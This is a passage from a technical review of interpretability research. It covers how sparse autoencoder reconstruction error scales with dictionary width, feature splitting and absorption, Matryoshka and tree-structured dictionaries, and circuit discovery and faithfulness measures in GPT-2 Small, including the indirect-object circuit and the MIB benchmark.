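Widening a dictionary might also reveal little that is new. So far a feature has meant a single direction, present to a greater or lesser degree, but some concepts may need more than one dimension. For example, a model could represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which takes two dimensions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) works out how such curved families, or manifolds, could affect an SAE. Here it helps to distinguish the features in the model from the entries in the SAE's dictionary.

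In their model, training divides N dictionary entries among the features. Feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ, and devoting nᵢ entries to it leaves an error Lᵢ(nᵢ) whenever it occurs. The best dictionary minimises the sum of pᵢ × Lᵢ(nᵢ). An ordinary single-direction feature needs only one entry. If all features are like this, the SAE learns them from most to least frequent. If their frequencies are also proportional to i^(−(1+α)), the remaining error falls as N^(−α), so even this simple case produces a power law.

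On a circle, adding entries keeps helping, because each entry can cover a shorter arc and fit it better. If the error on a curved family with n entries falls as n^(−β), the benefit of one more entry shrinks as n^(−(1+β)), while the benefit of discovering the i-th feature shrinks as i^(−(1+α)). If β is less than α, the curved family's benefits shrink more slowly, and it absorbs a growing share of the dictionary. When every feature is a curved family, the number of features discovered by a dictionary of N entries grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, widening the dictionary tenfold yields 5.4 times as many features.

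A single common curved feature can take up most of a dictionary. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most frequent feature was curved and all the others were single directions. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary with 100 million entries discovered only 3 million features, and the other 97 million entries went to the curved one. The error still fell along a smooth power law as the dictionary grew. A plot of the error alone would therefore show steady improvement, even though almost all the new entries were describing finer pieces of a feature the SAE had already found.

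It isn't clear whether real SAEs behave this way. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial shapes and found that the result depended on the shape. On the surface of a sphere, thousands of entries could keep reducing the error. When the distance from the centre also varied, from 0.5 to 2, extra entries soon stopped helping, and the SAEs didn't divide the shape into small pieces. If features in language models vary in strength like this, the problem may never arise. Even if it does, the theory predicts that the error will keep falling as a power law, but more slowly, rather than reach a floor.

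### The curve differs from layer to layer

The GPT-4 law describes one layer. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) used 844 existing public SAEs to fit similar curves at all 68 layers of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. Error fell with width much faster at some layers than at others, and they looked for an explanation in the shape of the activations.

Zaher and colleagues measured two main properties of the activations, intrinsic dimension and curvature. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying among the activations. Curvature is how much the activations bend away from a flat surface. A straight line and a circle both have an intrinsic dimension of one, but only the circle is curved. To estimate curvature, they fitted a flat space to the activations around a point and measured how much worse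 the fit became when they used the 200 nearest neighbours instead of the 30 nearest.

A simple calculation shows why dimension should affect the rate. If n points are spread over a surface with m dimensions, the gaps between them shrink as n^(−1/m), so the squared distance from an activation to the nearest point shrinks as n^(−2/m). Halving the squared distance takes 32 times as many points in 10 dimensions and about 1,000 times as many in 20. An SAE does better because it combines several features, but improvement still gets harder as the dimension rises. At the layers that Zaher and colleagues studied most closely, the intrinsic dimension was about 15 to 26.

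In the 9-billion-parameter model, curvature alone explained 93% of the variation between layers in how fast the error fell, and intrinsic dimension 81%. The two rise and fall together in real models, so their effects can't be separated from these figures alone. Zaher and colleagues therefore built 150 artificial surfaces, varying the two independently, and trained SAEs of five widths on each. For surfaces with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell, and curvature only 9%. For the error left at the greatest width, curvature explained 51% and intrinsic dimension 23%. The SAEs reconstructed perfectly flat surfaces almost without error.

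The difference matters for extrapolation. Most layers had SAEs of only two widths in common, too few to fit a floor, so Zaher and colleagues first fitted a plain power law everywhere. At three layers of the smaller model, they had enough widths to fit the law both with and without a floor. Without a floor, the exponent fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature increased, which made the more curved layers appear to improve more slowly. With a floor, the exponent was between 0.38 and 0.40 at all three, so the layers were improving at nearly the same rate but towards different floors. For the most curved layer, the plain power law predicts that halving the error takes about 320 times the width. The version with a floor predicts that six times the width will halve the reducible part of the error, and that no width will reduce the rest.

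Zaher and colleagues also attribute the floor to curvature. Any k features span a flat space, so a curved surface must deviate from it, and they argue that some error would remain even with infinitely many features. This can't be right in the strict limit, because an SAE may choose different features for every activation, and in the limiting case that Gao and colleagues describe, there is a feature pointing in the direction of each activation. Curvature can make progress very slow, but it can't stop it. Zaher and colleagues conclude, more cautiously than they argue, that extra width reduces the error only slowly over the range people can train.

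Incomplete training may also explain some of the flattening. In the public Gemma SAEs, the training budget grew more slowly than the width, so the widest dictionaries were the furthest from convergence. At the first two layers of the larger model, the SAE with 128,000 features had a higher error than the one with 16,000 at the same sparsity. A wider dictionary can represent anything a narrower one can, so the higher error must be a failure of training. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, saw something similar in Qwen3, another family of open models. On the outputs of attention layers, dictionaries with 65,000 features restored the model's performance less reliably than dictionaries with 16,000. They suspect that the larger dictionaries split stable features into less consistent pieces, but they didn't test this.

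### A few enormous activations

The same activation error can raise loss by different amounts in different layers or models, so it helps to measure directly how much a model's predictions suffer when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026), Delisle and Tan trained small SAEs at the middle layer of several models, with four times as many features as the activation has dimensions and 64 of them active. They then replaced the activations with the reconstructions and measured how much the cross-entropy loss increased.

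| Model | Intact loss | Added by a standard SAE | Added when the dominant direction bypasses the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.107 | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 0.078 |

Splicing the dictionary's reconstruction into Gemma-2-9B raises the model's loss by 0.080 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), so the model gives the correct next token about 8% less probability, on a geometric average. That is a fairly small increase for a dictionary of only 14,336 features, though the test used short Wikipedia passages, the same kind of text as the training data. Each figure also covers a single layer, and errors can build up when reconstructions replace many layers at once.

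The last column deals with massive activations, in which a handful of an activation's numbers become enormous at a few tokens, often the first one in a passage. Attention heads attend to these tokens by default. The values are so large that in most of the models in the table, over 95% of the variance in the activations lies along a single direction. Training an SAE to minimise squared error therefore strongly favours reproducing that direction accurately, which many different combinations of features can do. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active features were used to reproduce that direction, leaving almost none for the rest of the activation.

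Delisle and Tan subtracted the direction's component from each activation, trained the SAE on the remainder, and added the exact component back after reconstruction. This reduced the splice cost by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 0.115 to 0.065, but by under 3% in Gemma-2-9B, where the direction carries a smaller share of the variance.

The dominant direction also distorts variance explained. The standard SAE for Qwen explained 99.96% of the total variance, but 99.89% of the variance lay along that one direction, which the SAE reproduced almost perfectly. It missed about a third of the remaining 0.11%, or only about 0.04% of the total. With the direction removed, the SAE missed 22% of the remainder instead of 33%. A plot of variance explained against width would have looked flat just below 100%, with most of what the SAE still had to learn confined to the last few hundredths of a percentage point.

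Massive activations probably don't explain the floors. Gao and colleagues scaled every activation to the same length before training. Delisle and Tan examined the GPT-2 dictionaries that OpenAI had released, which use the same scaling, and found that the error outside the dominant direction was only about 3% higher than the total error indicated. Engels and colleagues still found a floor after skipping the first 200 tokens of every passage, as did Zaher and colleagues after discarding the most extreme tokens when they averaged the error.

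### Too few features, or the wrong kind

If a dictionary is too narrow, the remedy is to put more effort into the same method, but most of that effort would be wasted if straight directions are the wrong building blocks. These cases are hard to distinguish from the error curve alone, since a slow power law can look like a floor. A fairer test would be to train every SAE in a series to convergence, fit curves with and without a floor to the errors of the narrower ones, and see which curve better predicts the error of the widest. Gao and colleagues had a converged series, but only for one layer of GPT-4, and it couldn't include their widest SAE. The public Gemma SAEs cover every layer but aren't equally well trained.

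The entries in a wider dictionary provide more direct evidence. If the narrow SAE was missing features, the new entries should respond to concepts that no earlier entry captured. If the new entries are dividing up a curved family, many should point in nearly the same direction as their neighbours. Michaud and colleagues suggest measuring the angle between each entry and its closest neighbour. They found differences between language and vision models, but the results did not settle the question for either.

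Changing the kind of dictionary while holding the budget fixed requires no extrapolation. Engels and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that SAEs might need a small channel for directions that are always active, alongside the sparse features. Delisle and Tan's bypass is such a channel, one direction wide. For a fair comparison, they also trained versions with 63 sparse features plus the bypass, keeping the total at 64. In Qwen, these versions kept 99% of the improvement, so part of the problem for that model was the wrong kind of dictionary. Widening the dictionary doesn't seem to fix this. When they doubled the width of a standard SAE for GPT-2, the number of features devoted to the dominant direction stayed at about 64.

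But GPT-2's dictionary was also too narrow over this range, and widening it reduced the error outside the dominant direction. There, the SAE left 17.6% of the variance unexplained with 1,536 features, 14.9% with 3,072 and 13.1% with 6,144. Adding the bypass at the middle width lowered the figure only to 14.4%, so doubling the number of features helped more. The returns diminished, with the first doubling cutting the error by 15% and the second by 12%, and about a fifth of the features in the widest SAE were dead.

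In most of the other models, the bypass removed only 1% to 5% of the error outside the dominant direction, so most of that error is still unexplained. If curvature causes it, an SAE with both curved and straight pieces should leave less error than an ordinary SAE with the same number of parameters and active features, and the improvement should be largest at the layers where Zaher and colleagues found the highest floors. If the improvement were no larger there than at the flatter layers, curvature would be a poor explanation, and the case for training wider dictionaries to convergence would be stronger.

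## Arranging features from coarse to fine

Widening a dictionary lowers the reconstruction error, but graceful improvement also requires that what an analyst learned from the narrow dictionary stays true. An ordinary series of SAEs doesn't ensure this, because as the dictionary grows, a general feature may split into several specific ones or stop firing on some of the cases it used to cover.

### Splitting and absorption

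In feature splitting, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. *A is for Absorption* (2024) gives the example of a mathematics feature that splits into features for algebra, geometry and so on. This would do little harm if the general feature stayed in the dictionary, but it may disappear, leaving mathematics represented only by what the specific features have in common. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Leask and colleagues that when the dictionary doubled in size, only a third of the larger one's features represented new concepts. The rest resembled concepts the smaller one already had.

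In feature absorption, a general feature remains but stops firing on inputs that a more specific feature covers. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small TinyStories model. In the SAE with 300 features, one feature fired on female words such as "she", "her", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name now had its own feature. An analyst who still read the general feature as "female words" would wrongly conclude that the model didn't treat Lily as female.

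Absorption happens because training favours dictionaries that use few active features. Suppose the model represents "female" with a vector p and adds a second vector c for the name Lily, so that "she" gives the activation p and "Lily" gives p + c. A dictionary with the directions p and c needs one active feature for "she" and two for "Lily", while a dictionary with p and p + c needs only one for each. Both dictionaries reconstruct the two activations perfectly, so a plot of reconstruction error wouldn't show the difference. But training favours the second, in which the "female" feature doesn't activate on "Lily".

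Researchers usually measure absorption with first letters. They train a simple classifier, or probe, to recognise from the model's activations whether a token begins with a given letter, such as E. They then find the SAE features that correspond to "begins with E" and count how often these don't activate on a token that begins with E, and a feature for that particular token activates instead. On Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues found an absorption rate of 0.49 for a standard SAE with 65,536 features, of which 40 were active on average. The same SAE spread the information about each letter over three features.

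Absorption, which makes general features less reliable, gets worse as SAEs get wider. *From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard SAEs with 2,048 features explained 61% of the variance, the usual measure of fidelity, and those with 16,384 explained 71%. But their score on an absorption test, where higher is better, fell from 0.988 to 0.844.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues proposed the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. It puts the features of a single dictionary in a fixed order and trains several prefixes of that order to reconstruct the activation alone. Their main version has prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 features. A training step works as follows:

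1. Encode a batch of activations with the whole dictionary, and keep only the strongest scores.
2. Rebuild each activation from the active features among the first 2,048, and record the squared error.
3. Add the contributions of the active features among the next 4,096, and record the error again. Repeat this until the whole dictionary is in use.
4. Add up the five errors, and adjust the encoder and the dictionary to reduce the total.

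If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features, the training loss is the sum of ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² over the five values of m, plus a small term that discourages dead features. A feature in the first group affects all five errors, while one in the last group affects only the fifth. Training therefore tends to put widely useful concepts early and specific ones late.

This also penalises absorption. Suppose that the "female" feature is in the first group, the "Lily" feature is in a later one, and p and c have length 1 and are at right angles. If the "female" feature fires on "Lily", the first prefix reconstructs p and its squared error is 1, compared with 2 if the feature doesn't fire. The "Lily" feature can't reduce the first prefix's error, because that prefix doesn't include it.

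At 40 active features, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the standard SAE, and needed one feature per letter instead of three. It explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the standard SAE, and took about 50% longer to train. With more active features, the model had about the same loss when running on either SAE's reconstructions.

Bussmann and colleagues also tested whether single features captured useful concepts. For 35 yes-or-no tasks on topics such as profession, sentiment and language, they picked the most relevant feature and trained a simple classifier on it. The Matryoshka SAEs beat standard ones at every sparsity level. They were also considerably better at removing a false association from a classifier. In that test, a classifier learns from biased data in which, for example, nurses are always female. Researchers then ablate the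 gender features and check whether it can still identify the profession. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, almost all the Matryoshka scores held steady or improved, while other designs' scores often fell. On models trained only to play board games, however, the Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage.

The nesting itself seems to cause some of the increase in the model's loss on the reconstructions. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the smaller prefixes less weight in the training loss, the model's loss returned to the level it has with a standard SAE, but absorption got worse.

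Narrow dictionaries also have their own fault, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. If a dictionary has no room for a specific feature, it may mix part of that feature into a general one. In one simulation, an SAE had a single feature to represent two concepts. The second concept occurred only when the first did, in a fifth of those cases. The feature pointed mainly towards the first concept, but also about a quarter as strongly towards the second, because this lowered the average squared error. The first prefix of a Matryoshka SAE is in effect a narrow SAE, so it is also prone to hedging.

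To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unextended copy. They measured how much more the old features had shifted along the directions of the new ones than along random directions. The shift was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536. Changing the weights of the prefixes can balance hedging against absorption, though Chanin and colleagues could not eliminate either.

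Hedging probably does less damage to a coarse explanation than absorption. In the simulation, the feature's direction was slightly wrong, but mixing in the second concept didn't make the feature fire on any extra inputs. A label such as "female words" would still be correct, whereas absorption gives the label exceptions that the analyst doesn't know about.

### Dictionaries with an explicit tree

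A Matryoshka SAE only puts general features before specific ones, while several later designs also record which specific features belong under which general ones.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which every general feature has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 sub-features. The small SAE runs only when its general feature is active, and it contributes one sub-feature. For example, the activation for a corgi would be the direction for "dog" plus a correction that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. On Gemma-2-2B, this design reconstructed activations better than a flat SAE and had less absorption. However, the reconstruction comparison gave the hierarchical design an advantage, because both designs had 32 active general features but the hierarchical one could add a sub-feature to each,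 for up to 64 active features in total.

A translation test gives some evidence that the general features became more general. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest features at the end of each version. Two versions with no features in common would have 16 unshared features. The average between English and French was 9.8 for the flat SAE and 8.4 for the tree. Between French and Spanish, it was 7.2 and 5.7. The tree's features overlapped more across languages, but about half still differed between English and French.

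Luo and colleagues trained four SAEs together, each twice as wide as the last, and linked each feature to a parent in the next narrower SAE. Their training loss penalised any difference between a parent's contribution to the reconstruction and the combined contribution of its children. They also sometimes replaced a parent with its children at random, so that the two would become interchangeable. Every 5,000 steps, they reassigned parents by similarity and left the 20% of features with the weakest matches without a parent. In one resulting tree, a broad feature for science, technology and research had a child for scientific disciplines. The disciplines feature had one child for the word "science" and related words, and another for names such as "biology" and "physics".

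| Features | Variance explained, separate SAEs | Variance explained, linked SAEs | Absorption score, separate SAEs | Absorption score, linked SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.613 | 0.612 | 0.988 | 0.983 |
| 4,096 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 0.974 | 0.981 |
| 8,192 | 0.684 | 0.685 | 0.901 | 0.951 |
| 16,384 | 0.712 | 0.710 | 0.844 | 0.922 |

Linking the SAEs barely reduced the variance explained and roughly halved the drop in the absorption score at the greatest width. But the score still fell as the dictionaries grew, and a child feature could still fire without its parent. Luo and colleagues counted how often a parent's activity broke the rule that a parent is active whenever at least one of its children is. The mismatch was 21.3 with the full method and 29.7 without the penalty on differences between parents and children.

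*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) made the link strict, so that a child feature can fire only if its parent does. It also showed that this isn't enough. One feature in its dictionary fired mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Another fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", and whenever it did, the time feature was weakly active too. Co-activation alone would therefore make the political feature a child of the time feature, even though political parties aren't a kind of time. To exclude such cases, the paper added a second condition, that both the parent's and the child's directions must help to reconstruct the child's concept.

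In GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 features, their SAE roughly matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, but reconstructed activations better. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they seem to cover different cases. But the rigid structure left many features dead, and some pairs still failed the second condition.

Faults in the features can also carry over to the trees that organise them. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested current designs on images and found that absorption systematically degraded the hierarchies. It occurred in both the all-or-nothing form described above and a gradual form.

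### Successive refinement

Whether a coarse description can be refined into a fine one without waste is a precise question in information theory, and William Equitz and Thomas Cover answered it for data compression in *Successive Refinement of Information* (1991). They used the rate-distortion function R(D), the smallest number of bits per symbol that can describe a long sequence of data with an average error of at most D. Suppose a sender first transmits a coarse description with error D₁, using R(D₁) bits per symbol, and later adds enough bits to reduce the error to D₂. If the total is only R(D₂), the sender has lost nothing by starting with the coarse version, and the data source is *successively refinable*.

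Normally distributed numbers can be described coarsely and then refined without wasting bits, if error is measured as squared error. When their variance is 1, reaching an average squared error of D takes R(D) = ½ log₂(1/D) bits per number, so one bit brings the error down to 1/4 and two bits bring it down to 1/16. The second bit can extend the first description. Equitz and Cover proved that a source can be refined this way exactly when some best coarse reconstruction can be derived from a best fine one without consulting the original data again. Some sources don't meet this condition.

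Rounding is a simple example of how refinement can fail, although the theorem concerns long sequences encoded together. Suppose a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and we record only which interval it is in. The best two intervals meet at 1/2, but the best three meet at 1/3 and 2/3. If we have already chosen the halves, we can only get a third interval by dividing one of them. This gives a mean squared error of 0.0130, 41% more than the 0.0093 for equal thirds. Going from two intervals to four adds no such penalty, because the best four are the halves cut in half.

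Bussmann and colleagues compared nested prefixes of a 36,864-feature Matryoshka SAE with five separate SAEs of the same widths and numbers of active features. The separate SAEs explained more variance, so nesting made reconstruction less accurate. The difference in the model's loss shrank with larger prefixes, which suggests that nesting mainly worsens the coarse descriptions.

The linked SAEs of Luo and colleagues lose almost no variance explained at any width, but they also fail this test. Each SAE is a complete dictionary, so a finer one replaces a coarser one instead of extending it, and an analyst who uses both has to read both. Their mismatch count is closer to Equitz and Cover's condition, because it measures how well the coarse features' activity follows from the fine features' activity.

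The analogy has limits. The theorem compares the best possible codes, whereas an SAE is one kind of code, and training may not find the best version of it. A nested SAE could therefore lose accuracy even if the activations were perfectly refinable. The number of active features is also a poor substitute for bits. Specifying which 40 features are active takes about 280 bits in a dictionary of 2,048 and about 480 in one of 65,536, not counting the bits for their strengths. Finally, a code can be successively refinable even if no part of it means anything to a person. The comparison can show how much accuracy is lost by arranging features from coarse to fine, but tests such as the one for absorption are needed to check whether the coarse features keep their meaning.

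### Choosing a scale by renormalisation

Renormalisation is the general method physicists use to find a coarse description that stays accurate after they remove the fine detail. In a chain of tiny magnets, for example, each magnet points up or down, and neighbours tend to align with a strength K. To make the description coarser, a physicist removes every second magnet by summing over both of its directions. The remaining magnets form a chain of the same kind with a new strength K′, where tanh K′ = (tanh K)². A strength of 1 becomes 0.66 after one round and 0.35 after two.

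The coarse chain still gives exactly the right probabilities for the magnets that remain, because the new strength includes the effect of the removed ones. Repeating the procedure also shows which quantities matter at large scales. Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows as the description becomes coarser and irrelevant if it shrinks.

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose to develop similar methods for neural networks. They compare feature splitting to an increase in resolution, as when a feature for scientists separates into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. But they want a measure of scale that reflects how the model itself organises information, rather than dictionary width, and a bound on how much the discarded detail can affect the model's behaviour. With such a bound, an analyst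 could rely on a coarse explanation without first working out the fine one.

This is still a research agenda. Greenspan and colleagues expect that researchers will have to discover the right scale, and they don't claim that neural networks are strictly renormalisable. Their clearest example is the diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, so the noise level provides a ready-made scale, though they describe even this parallel with physics as incomplete. For language models, they list several candidate scales, including context length, without settling on one.

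The magnet example also suggests a more favourable view of hedging. The strength K′ differs from K because it makes up for the missing magnets, and a coarse feature that leans towards concepts the dictionary leaves out makes up for their absence in a similar way. This is useful if the coarse description is meant to predict activations, but it is a fault if each feature is meant to represent a single concept.

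### Counting the bits in an explanation

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* offers a criterion for when it is worth dividing a part of an explanation into smaller ones. It defines the compositional description length of an explanation as

total length = bits for the wiring + bits for the parts + bits for interpreting the parts

The wiring is the diagram of how the parts connect. The paper proves that the total number of bits used for the wiring, the parts and the interpretation is an upper bound on the length of the shortest possible description of the explanation. Dividing a part improves this total if it saves at least as many bits on the wiring and the parts as it adds to the interpretation.

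The paper's hand-worked example is a classifier that takes 64 inputs and identifies two animals and two colours. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each part or connection as 16. As a single block, the classifier has 256 weights and three parts or connections, for a total of 2,096 bits. A version with separate but entangled parts for animals and colours takes 1,824 bits. Removing an unnecessary connection between them reduces this to 1,744.

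However, the result depends on how many bits it takes to describe each diagram element. The last version has six more elements than the single block and saves 448 bits on weights. If each element took more than about 75 bits, the single block would have the shorter description. The example also doesn't measure the effort of interpretation, and only assumes that separating animals from colours doesn't increase it. For a tree of features, this effort could matter most, since "Lily" should be easier to interpret for someone who already understands "female words". The paper reports no experiments on trained models, so it is unknown whether the trees that score best on the criterion would be the ones people find most useful.

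Even a reliable way to count the bits wouldn't guarantee graceful improvement. Under the paper's procedure, an analyst sets an error limit and then looks for the simplest explanation within it. If the analyst later tightens the limit, the new simplest explanation need not contain the old one, just as the best three intervals don't fit inside the best two.

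## Adding components to a circuit

A circuit is the set of parts of a model that produce one behaviour, and an analyst can refine it by adding parts. If the analyst ranks the parts once and always adds the next one on the list, every larger circuit contains all the smaller ones. The finer explanation then includes the coarse one, at least as a list of parts. A series of separately trained dictionaries doesn't guarantee this. Faithfulness generally rises as the circuit grows, but it can stall over a wide range of sizes, and it sometimes falls.

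### How researchers find a circuit

Researchers first draw the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs. The input to each node is a sum of contributions from earlier ones, and each contribution counts as a separate connection, or edge. GPT-2 Small has 156 nodes and 32,491 edges by the count of Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*. A typical search goes as follows:

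1. Choose a prompt, a corrupted version that calls for a different answer, and a number Y that measures the behaviour. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Y could be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability.
2. Score every edge by how much Y would change if the edge carried its value from the corrupted prompt.
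3. Keep the k edges with the largest scores, whether positive or negative.
4. Run the original prompt again, with the corrupted prompt's values on all the other edges.
5. Compute the faithfulness of the circuit, F(k) = (Y(circuit) − Y(corrupted)) / (Y(intact) − Y(corrupted)).

The formula has the same form as loss recovered. A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than the corrupted model and 1 if it matches the intact one.

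Measuring every edge's effect exactly would take a separate run per edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each edge's value by the gradient of Y, which measures how fast Y responds to a small change there. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass through the model. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the original input, since the gradient at a single point can be misleading. The estimates are rough, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that on one task they accounted for only about 27% of the variation in the exact effects. EAP still recovered known circuits better than a slower method that tests edges one by one, because only the ranking of the edges matters.

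### Naming the indirect object

The best-known circuit completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found it by hand in GPT-2 Small, working backwards from the output. At each stage they took the signals that heads sent along a particular route, replaced them with their values from a sentence with three unrelated names, and looked for the heads where this changed the answer most.

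The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups, and its core carries out three steps. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads move this information to the end of the sentence, where they steer the next group away from "John". Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two smaller groups help to detect the repeated name. Another group, the negative name-movers, makes the correct answer less likely, possibly to avoid a heavy loss when the model is wrong.

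Wang and colleagues found the seventh group, the backup name-movers, by accident. They knocked out all the name-movers at once and expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over the copying. Before the knockout, some of these backup heads behaved much like ordinary name-movers, while others did something different.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

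An explanation that lists only the ordinary name-movers would reproduce the model's answers but be wrong about what happens when those name-movers fail. Wang and colleagues therefore set three criteria. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when circuit C runs and everything outside it is set to its average value over the three-name sentences. M is the whole model, and C \ K is the circuit with the components K knocked out.

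- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every subset K of C.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in C, there is a set K of other components in C for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms and gives the right answer if either works. A circuit with just one of them is perfectly faithful. But it is incomplete, because if K is that whole mechanism, knocking out K makes the circuit fail while the model still gives the right answer through the other. Once both are in the circuit, neither seems necessary, because removing a part of one leaves the other working. The minimality test can therefore knock out a set K first, since every part of one mechanism matters once the other is gone.

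The full model had a logit difference of 3.56, meaning that it gave "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John" on a geometric average. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46, or 13%, lower. Every head passed the minimality test by changing the score by at least 1% of the original difference, though some only slightly exceeded that threshold.

Completeness was harder to establish. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test exhaustively. When Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, the gap between the circuit and the model stayed small. They then built subsets one head at a time, always adding the head that widened the gap most. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The subsets with the largest gaps mixed heads from several groups and usually had no obvious interpretation.

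They also tested a smaller, naive circuit without the backup and negative name-movers. Its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the model's, so the additional heads made the full circuit less faithful. But the naive circuit did much worse when random sets or whole groups of heads were removed. Adding the backup heads corrected a real mistake in the explanation, but looks like wasted effort if faithfulness is the only measure.

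The coarse account was useful despite these gaps. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning John again instead gave 0.4%. They acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. The explanation also doesn't cover the MLPs, which they left running throughout, and the model can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are knocked out.

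### Reading the size-faithfulness curve

Elimadi measured how faithfulness on this task changes with the number of edges in the circuit. He continued training two copies of GPT-2 Small on the same billion tokens, one normally and one adversarially. The adversarial training taught the second copy to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its input vectors. Both copies still chose the right name over 99% of the time. He then ranked each model's edges with EAP-IG and averaged the results over 200 prompts.

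| Edges kept | Share of all edges | Faithfulness, standard model | Faithfulness, adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.1% | −1.08 | −0.89 |
| 128 | 0.4% | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| 512 | 1.6% | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 3.1% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 6.2% | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 12% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 25% | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 49% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 32,491 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

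The standard model needs 4,000 edges to reach 90% faithfulness and 16,000 to reach 95%, while the adversarially trained one needs 1,000 and 2,000. These are the smallest sizes tested that reached each level, so the actual minimums may be as low as half these numbers. The percentages can't be compared with the 87% that Wang and colleagues' circuit achieved, because the baselines differ. Elimadi's corrupted prompts swap the two names, so a circuit with no preference between them scores 50% if the swap exactly reverses the model's preference.

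With only 32 edges in the circuit, both models favour the wrong name more strongly than they do on the corrupted prompt. Elimadi suggests this is because edges are ranked by the size of their effect, regardless of sign, so some of those included push against the right answer. The standard model's curve rises steeply up to about 1,000 edges, then nearly levels off. Going from 1,000 to 8,000 edges adds only four percentage points, but doubling to 16,000 adds seven. An analyst who stopped at 8,000 could have wrongly concluded that more edges could not improve the result much further, although a circuit with half the model's edges would be very hard to understand.

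The adversarially trained model's advantage at 90% and 95% held for all four adversarially trained models that passed Elimadi's checks, and for another pair trained on different text. However, the advantage came from changing the model, which also lowered its score on a second task, completing a range of years with a later year, from 0.67 to 0.44. The adversarially trained model used 26% fewer sparse-autoencoder features than the standard model on the naming task, but its circuit needed more edges to reach 70% faithfulness.

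A curve like this also depends on how good the search is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that edge pruning, which learns directly which edges to keep, finds circuits in GPT-2 with less than half the edges that EAP needs for the same faithfulness. The edge counts in the table are therefore upper limits on the number needed. A different set of 3,000 edges might reach 95% in the standard model.

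### The MIB benchmark

Comparing two methods at one circuit size can favour whichever happens to do well there. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, introduced in *MIB* (2025), avoids this by combining faithfulness over all sizes. If k is the share of edges in the circuit and f(k) its faithfulness,

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

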